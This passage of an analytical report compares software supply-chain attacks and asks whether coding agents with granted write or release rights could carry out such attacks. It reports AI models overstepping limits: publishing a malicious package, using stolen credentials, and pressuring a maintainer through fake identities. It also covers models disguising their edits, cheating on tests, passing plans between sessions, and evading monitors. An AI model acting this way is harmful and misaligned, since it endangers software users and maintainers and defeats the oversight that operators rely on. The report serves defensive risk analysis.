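ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, was probably the largest case of 2026 by downloads. It began at about 09:00 UTC on 4 August through a maintainer's GitHub account, according to Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026). StepSecurity counted 444 harmful packages in under four hours. Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) puts the packages' combined monthly installs at two billion, while Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* puts monthly downloads at over 1.3 billion.

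These totals describe normal traffic for all versions of the packages. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, detected the worm running in 10 environments and found 453 public repositories, across five accounts, that matched the way the worm stored stolen data. Unit 42 can't see every network, so the worm surely spread further, but there is little evidence of that.

There is much more evidence of stolen data from the attack on Trivy, a free security scanner that many pipelines run automatically. In late February, an attacker used a misconfigured workflow at Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, to steal a privileged token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) identifies the February attacker as an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and says a different group, TeamPCP, later used the access that remained.

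Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that at about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, attackers moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's main GitHub component to altered code. They also published a malicious version of the scanner. The altered component stole secrets and then ran the normal scan, so the job seemed to finish as usual. Aqua contained the attack in about three hours, but the attackers got back in three days later and published more malicious code.

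The stolen credentials included a token for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March, seven months before the LiteLLM attack described earlier, the attackers used it to release two harmful versions. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. A bug in the malware made infected machines run out of memory, and an engineer whose computer froze traced the problem to LiteLLM.

SOCRadar writes that 40 minutes at LiteLLM's 3.4 million downloads a day would mean hundreds of thousands of installs. That rate works out to about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes, and not all of them would have been of the newest version.

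In August security companies published analyses of the data the attackers captured. CloudSEK linked it to more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 files, but told The Hacker News (2026) that neither figure was a count of victims. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* describes the 434,000 as potentially exposed pipelines, though the company told The Hacker News it had not removed duplicates from that figure. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, from the security company Hudson Rock, matched 118,829 captured pipeline jobs to 2,488 company domains, an average of about 48 jobs per domain.

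The timing suggests that the stolen data came from the Trivy compromise, although Hudson Rock attributes it to LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that the attackers had collected data from 2,085 of them, or 95%, before the harmful LiteLLM versions existed. The earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers moved Trivy's labels. SOCRadar rates only 56% of its matches as high confidence, so the number of organisations is approximate.

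Investigators or the victims themselves have confirmed harm to three organisations that used the altered software. The security company Checkmarx said the attackers had used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its GitHub repositories and publish harmful files. The AI company Mercor said the compromise of LiteLLM had affected it. Investigators have published a detailed account of what happened at the European Commission.

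The European Commission received the altered version of Trivy through its normal updates. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, the attackers obtained one of the Commission's Amazon cloud keys on 19 March and began searching for more secrets the same day. The Commission's security team got its first alerts on 24 March. By the time the Commission cut off access, the attackers had copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data relating to up to 71 clients of its web hosting service. Another group published the data on 28 March. The key also had management rights over other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had used them.

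### The cases compared

A question mark in the table means that a count or date is uncertain. "Preparation" is the time between the earliest known break-in or contribution and the harmful release.

| Case | Preparation | Time until discovery | Received | Ran | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | 6 months? | About 9 months | Up to 18,000 customers | Unknown | About 100 organisations |
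| Codecov | Unknown | 60 days | Up to 29,000 customers? | Unknown | Hundreds? |
| 3CX | Months? | Weeks? | Unknown share of 600,000 customers | Unknown | Fewer than 10 machines? |
| xz | 28 months | 34 days | Users of test and fast-moving Linux versions | Unknown | None known |
| tj-actions | 14 weeks | Hours | 5,416 public repositories referred to it | 614 | Unknown, but 218 exposed secrets |
| Shai-Hulud 2 | 6 days at PostHog | 3 days? | Unknown | At least 6,943 machines | Unknown |
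| ChainDrop | Unknown | Hours | Unknown | At least 10 environments | Unknown |
| Trivy and LiteLLM | 3 weeks | 3 hours for Trivy, 40 minutes for LiteLLM | Unknown | About 2,200 to 2,500 organisations? | At least 3 |

The newer attacks were discovered much sooner, but loud attacks are easier to find, and a quiet one from 2026 might still be running. The last column is the least reliable because a company that finds an intruder may not know, or may not disclose, how they got in.

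### Why wide delivery often does little harm

Sometimes attackers want few victims. The SolarWinds attackers were after intelligence from particular governments and companies, and each extra network they entered gave another security team a chance to notice them. Google reports that tampering with a vendor's code or updates remains rare, and that most of the cases it identified in 2025 and early 2026 were espionage operations that deliberately targeted few victims.

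Labour also limits how far these compromises spread. Malware can copy secrets from thousands of machines automatically, but someone then has to work out what each secret gives access to, whether it still works and what is worth taking. Hudson Rock found many files that contained usable secrets but no sign of which company they belonged to. Attackers can sell what they don't have time to use, and SOCRadar saw a broker offering the Trivy and LiteLLM data on Telegram.

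Where the code runs matters at least as much as how many machines it reaches. The September npm code ran almost everywhere but was useful to the attackers only in a browser handling cryptocurrency. The altered Trivy ran in pipelines, where a single job might hold a permanent cloud key with management rights. If the hotel-booking company's pipeline had run the altered Trivy with just a read-only token that expired after the job, the company would have appeared in the same dataset as the Commission but probably lost nothing.

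Early reports can also count every recipient as a victim, because the number of recipients is the first figure available. In November 2026 an attacker took over the update system of cPGuard, a security program for web hosting servers. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that nearly 3,000 customer servers received the malicious update. *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that confirmed theft was limited to 32 files retrieved from the vendor's server.

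### Automatic updates and shared build components

Automatic updates increase the share of users who install a harmful release before anyone finds it. If 10% of the date library's remaining users update each day, about 1% will have a bad version after three hours and 97% after 34 days, the time xz's backdoor went unnoticed. If automatic updates raise the daily rate to 50%, the three-hour share rises to about 8%. The update rate matters most when the bad release is found quickly, because after a month nearly everyone has it at either rate.

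A shared build component runs one maintainer's code in thousands of pipelines, often with access to their secrets. Compromising it can also let attackers publish releases of other projects. Attackers used the SpotBugs token to reach reviewdog and then tj-actions, and went from Trivy to LiteLLM. Each step gave them a new set of users who could receive a harmful release, including people who had never heard of the project where the attack began.

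Worms automate the spread from one publisher to the next. If each infected publisher leads to more than one other, the number grows until people remove packages and revoke tokens faster than the worm can use them. A worm can also publish files faster than any maintainer can review them. In May 2026, attackers using a version of Shai-Hulud published 84 harmful files across 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, according to Unit 42.

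### Fast detection and version pinning

Discovery has often depended on luck, as with Freund's half-second delay and the LiteLLM bug. npm attacks now tend to be found sooner because several security companies scan new releases automatically. Removing the release stops further installs, but secrets the attackers have copied keep working. Aqua contained the first Trivy attack in three hours, yet the attackers still had the Commission's key five days later. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use credentials from the campaign long after the original compromise.

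Pipelines that had pinned Trivy's or tj-actions' components to an earlier commit kept running the old code even when the version labels pointed to the new code. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected by the March attack because it pinned its dependencies. But LiteLLM's own pipeline installed the latest Trivy without pinning it, which is how the attackers got the publishing token.

Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version is already harmful, or if a tool updates the pin automatically within minutes of a release. Pinning also has to cover components that other components bring in. The engineer whose computer froze had never chosen to install LiteLLM, which came with a Cursor plug-in.

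Waiting two days before installing updates, as discussed earlier, would have kept out the harmful LiteLLM versions and most of ChainDrop's, but not SolarWinds' updates or xz 5.6.0, which went undetected for weeks or months. Codecov's customers could not have delayed the update, because their pipelines fetched the current script on every run. They could have compared the script's fingerprint with the published one before running it, which is how a customer eventually found the attack.

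## Whether granted access removes the costliest step of an attack

To harm people through software they trust, an attacker has to choose a target, gain the right to change or release its code, write harmful code, get it past review, keep it hidden until it runs, and use the result. A coding agent with write access already has the right to change the code. How much effort this saves depends on how hard that right was to get for attackers who had to obtain it themselves.

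### What each step has cost

| Step | What it took in past attacks | What remains for an agent with granted rights |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Research on one project, or automatic tests of thousands of repositories | No choice, because the operator assigns the project |
| Gain commit or release rights | Anything from one GitHub issue, probably, at Cline to years of useful contributions at xz | Nothing, if the rights cover what the attack needs |
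| Write harmful code | A short script for the secret thieves of autumn 2026, an elaborate hidden program for xz | The same work, which suits a coding agent |
| Pass review | Little or nothing where a stolen account could bypass the rules | Whatever the project requires of its own agents |
| Stay hidden until it runs | Minutes for a job that steals secrets, months for SolarWinds | The same, but with fewer warning signs, such as an unfamiliar login |
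| Exploit the results | Manual work on a small share of the victims | The same, unless the harm is immediate, as when code deletes data |

The effort needed to gain access rights varies widely. In the xz attack, 17 of the 28 months of preparation passed before the attacker published a first release. The wfx-loot attackers used stolen logins. At SolarWinds, much of the known effort came after the break-in, when the attackers tested altered builds and chose their victims.

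Gaining access therefore seems to have been the hardest step mainly at projects that protected it well. If a project leaves a working token in a public file, an outsider can get in with hardly any effort, so granted access saves an agent very little. At a careful project, an agent may be given access that an outsider would need years to gain.

One attack by an AI agent left a log detailed enough to compare the length of its steps. In a 2026 evaluation described below, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during a session of 1,881 actions. According to Anthropic, the agent had settled on this plan by about action 69 and published the package between actions 1,395 and 1,450. About 70% of the session passed between the decision and the first upload, and the agent spent much of that stretch trying to register an account. Collecting and using one victim's credentials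 took only about 100 actions.

An agent that already had a publishing token could have skipped most of that work. But the work gained Mythos 5 only an account, which anyone may open, and a package name that nobody else had registered, with no users. Control of a package that thousands of companies already install is much harder to get, and a maintainer who gives an agent release rights hands over that control.

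### The argument, premise by premise

Safety tests often measure how well a model can break into computer systems. The argument from granted access is that a coding agent may not need this skill:

1. A supply-chain attack requires the right to change or release code that other people will run.
2. An outsider needs hacking skill, a stolen credential or a lot of patience to get this right.
3. Operators give it to coding agents for ordinary work.
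4. Misusing it takes only ordinary programming skill, which the agents have.
5. A lack of hacking skill therefore doesn't stop an agent from carrying out such an attack.

The need for commit or release rights is hard to dispute. The claim about outsiders is true of careful projects, but often not of careless ones.

Whether operators let an agent change a repository directly depends on the product and its settings. An agent with a maintainer's broad token can do so, but Copilot's cloud agent can only propose changes, as any stranger can on most public projects. Copilot's main advantage over a stranger is that somebody requested its changes and expects them.

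The claim about programming skill is the weakest. The CyberDual study showed that it holds for writing the harmful code, but AI reviewers stopped most of the attacks in that study. An attacker who gets past review still has to avoid detection and use the access.

Hacking skill also no longer limits the strongest models much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The model had some help, because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

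Granted access would still matter for a model this capable. A break-in can set off alarms, and vendors run filters, called cyber classifiers, that block hacking attempts. A push with a valid token looks like normal work to both. A weaker and cheaper model might be unable to attack without access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) comes close to this argument. It warns that harm may arise when capable agents with privileged access exceed their authorised scope, as well as when people misuse public models.

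### A refused pull request and a published package

In two incidents from 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on the real internet during a cybersecurity exercise. It needed a maintainer's approval in only one of them, which allows a rough comparison.

AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, where the agents had to break in and find a protected piece of data. In 10 of 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, since some agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

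In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened a pull request containing malicious code in a real open-source project. It had no commit rights, so it researched the maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press for approval. According to the technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, one fake account posed as another person endorsing the change. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Separately, AISI's security team noticed the agent sending data through an anonymity network on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

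The Anthropic evaluation was also a break-in exercise, against a fictional company. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's setup instructions for staff included installing a package that didn't exist on PyPI. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name. The package ran on 15 real systems and was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages automatically. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that vendor's live database.

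| | AISI test | Anthropic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent needed | A maintainer's approval | A PyPI account and an unused package name |
| Who could refuse the code beforehand | The maintainer, who did | Nobody, once the agent had an account |
| Result | No merge | About an hour online, 15 systems ran it, the agent exploited one |
| Internet access | AISI allowed it on purpose | Open by mistake, though the prompt said there was none |
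| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off |
| Extent of the problem | Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Unauthorised access in 7 runs, one of which involved the package |

The difference in outcome supports the idea that the right to change trusted code is a real barrier, but one case on each side is too few to establish it. The Anthropic case also shows that an agent gains little from publishing rights alone, since it seems that only scanners installed its unknown package. With release rights to the date library, the same agent could have sent its code to companies that install every new version automatically.

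The two organisations' incident rates aren't comparable. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs. It later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Many of those transcripts came from quite different work, whereas every agent in the AISI test had open internet access and a difficult target.

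The design of the exercises affected how the agents behaved. Unlike ordinary coding tasks, both exercises told an agent to attack something. In some of the AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed, although agents also went too far in runs with correct instructions. OpenAI says the prompt named several systems as out of scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look.

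### Mistake or misalignment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of this defence in a later assessment. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was simulated, but Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue and was reckless about possible harm.

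The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. The original model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran parts of the session with stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged the possibility more often but was about as likely to carry on. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

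A coding agent could make the same kind of error without any instruction to attack. The agent at PocketOS, for example, apparently mistook a production volume for a test one, which allowed it to finish the repair it had started. Errors like this could turn granted access into serious harm even if the agent has no long-term aim. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents.

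Reminding Mythos 5 to touch nothing outside the named systems helped only briefly. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. An operator who writes "don't publish" at the start of a long coding session is relying on a similar instruction, whereas a token without publishing rights works equally well throughout the session.

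### How often agents exceed their instructions

The argument from granted access depends on how often an agent with commit rights would deliberately damage the software it works on. The available figures measure related behaviour, most of it milder.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. A company's choice of model may therefore greatly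 affect this risk.

In one of the scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. This resembles the accidental deletions described earlier more than sabotage. The benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent would plant a backdoor, hide one from a reviewer or keep a stolen credential for later. It also doesn't show how often agents cheat in everyday work, because the scenarios offer a chance to cheat and real tasks may not.

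Cheating could still be a warning sign. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later developed more serious misalignment.

Agents also break the rules of cybersecurity tests fairly often. In an AISI study of five models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI treats these rates as minimums, since its automatic monitor can miss cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether explicit rules reduce cheating. Across 22 models, the strictest prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

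In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. The case shows that pre-release tests can catch a problem before outside operators give the model any access, but not how often the model would have misused a repository token.

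Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how much the answer can depend on the task. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it searched for credentials more often, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket's examples of flagged behaviour include using a service's credential to read Slack messages and changing a deployment script to get around a production safeguard. These cases are probably the most relevant here because the agents were doing software work and nobody had asked them to attack anything.

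In simulated hacking exercises, the comparison between the two models was reversed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rate as 29.2%. AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block such attacks and had chosen difficult challenges like those in the real incidents. An agent fixing a date library should therefore attack far less often, but good behaviour on coding tasks may not carry over to an unusually frustrating one.

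### What developers conclude about their own models

Developers now publish assessments of whether their models might cause serious harm by acting on their own. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concludes that the model was probably its best-aligned so far, though it sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles. Anthropic also concludes that the model was much more capable than its predecessors, worked more autonomously and was better at evading restrictions. The risk could therefore rise even as alignment improves, because each failure could do more damage.

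METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that parts of the report would benefit from more analysis. According to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a section on an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. This suggests that even a developer that studies this risk closely can give agents more access than it meant to.

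OpenAI concludes that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. AISI's simulations are a reason to apply that conclusion only to the settings OpenAI tested. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. In a later reconstruction of that incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The trend is encouraging, although 30% is still high and the newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

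### Most repositories reach few users

An agent that sabotaged the hotel-booking company's website would harm one company and its guests, however easy the sabotage was. An agent works on whatever its operator assigns, whereas a human attacker can choose software that many systems depend on, such as xz. This is a good reason not to treat every agent with write access as capable of an attack on the scale of SolarWinds.

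However, one model can work in many repositories at once. Suppose operators run the same model in a million repositories, and one in 10,000 is a chokepoint. Copies of the model then have write access to about 100 chokepoints, although no copy chose its target. An outside attacker would have to get into each one separately. If the model has a harmful tendency, all the copies probably share it.

The same numbers also help defenders. A tendency that appears in every copy will show up mostly in the other 999,900 repositories, where someone may discover it before it does much damage. To avoid discovery, a misaligned model would have to behave well until it reached a repository that mattered, which requires judging its situation accurately. For most of a long session, Mythos 5 misjudged, or at least misdescribed, whether it was on the real internet. Better models may not have this weakness.

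### Concealment and the later steps remain

An attacker with commit rights can still fail at any later step. A reviewer may reject the code, a scanner may flag it, or a network rule may keep stolen secrets from leaving the runner. In the AISI test, the agent's attempts to cover its tracks didn't persuade the maintainer, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in the incidents it examined. Neither result is evidence that current agents could keep a backdoor secret for months.

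How much this protects depends on the attack. A lasting backdoor like the one in xz has to survive every review and update until somebody uses it. Stealing secrets takes far less time, and the attackers who altered Trivy obtained one of the European Commission's cloud keys the same day. Deleting a database needs no concealment once the command has run. Granted access therefore removes most of the work from quick, destructive attacks and a smaller share from attacks that must stay hidden for a long time.

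The later steps may also be easier for an agent than for a person. The work of sorting through stolen credentials has held human attackers back, but Mythos 5 needed only about 100 actions for a single victim. It isn't clear how well an agent would handle thousands of victims, or whether it could do so without attracting attention.

### Access split among many sessions

The attacker behind the xz backdoor followed one plan for more than two years. A coding agent typically works on one task for minutes or hours, with a credential that may expire when the session ends. The next task may go to a fresh copy with no memory of the last. To carry out a long attack, agents would need some way to pass the plan from one session to the next.

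An agent's view of its situation can change even within one session, and a secret plan might change just as easily. During the PyPI incident, Claude's software twice shortened Mythos 5's record of earlier work. Before the second time, the model almost never acknowledged, when asked, that its actions might affect real systems. Immediately afterwards, it did so about 40% of the time.

But the AISI test showed that separate agents can pass work on. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. Coding agents share an even more convenient place for messages, since a repository keeps notes, comments and standing instruction files from one session to the next. Anyone reviewing the repository can also read messages left there, so sharing an openly harmful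 plan this way would be risky.

Sessions may together create a vulnerability without communicating if each contributes a small weakness for the same reason. One copy of the agent might loosen a test because the test keeps failing, and another might later merge a flaw that the test would have caught, without either having planned an attack. Splitting access between sessions protects against this only if each session's limits also stop it from weakening the checks on the next.

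### Ordinary security practice still works

AISI recommends standard security measures as the most effective response, and its case supports this. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it in an isolated environment. At PyPI, automatic checks removed the Anthropic package within an hour. None of these defences required knowing that the attacker was an AI.

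When Anthropic tested its safeguards on the recorded incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on the model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation. All these tests used undisguised attacks on other people's systems, and a harmful line in an otherwise useful commit would be much harder for a monitor to detect.

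AISI also warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The maintainer was dealing with strangers who had new accounts and an unusual interest in one change. People usually trust an agent they installed themselves more than they would a stranger, especially if its last hundred changes were fine.

The practices most likely to work against a trusted agent are those that companies already use against dishonest or careless employees, such as narrow credentials, approval by a second person, and rules that stop the author of a change from releasing it. These practices remove some of the access that the argument assumes, so the argument applies less as more operators adopt them. The date library's maintainer could also read every change as suspiciously as the maintainer in the AISI case read the stranger's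 pull request, but would then lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.
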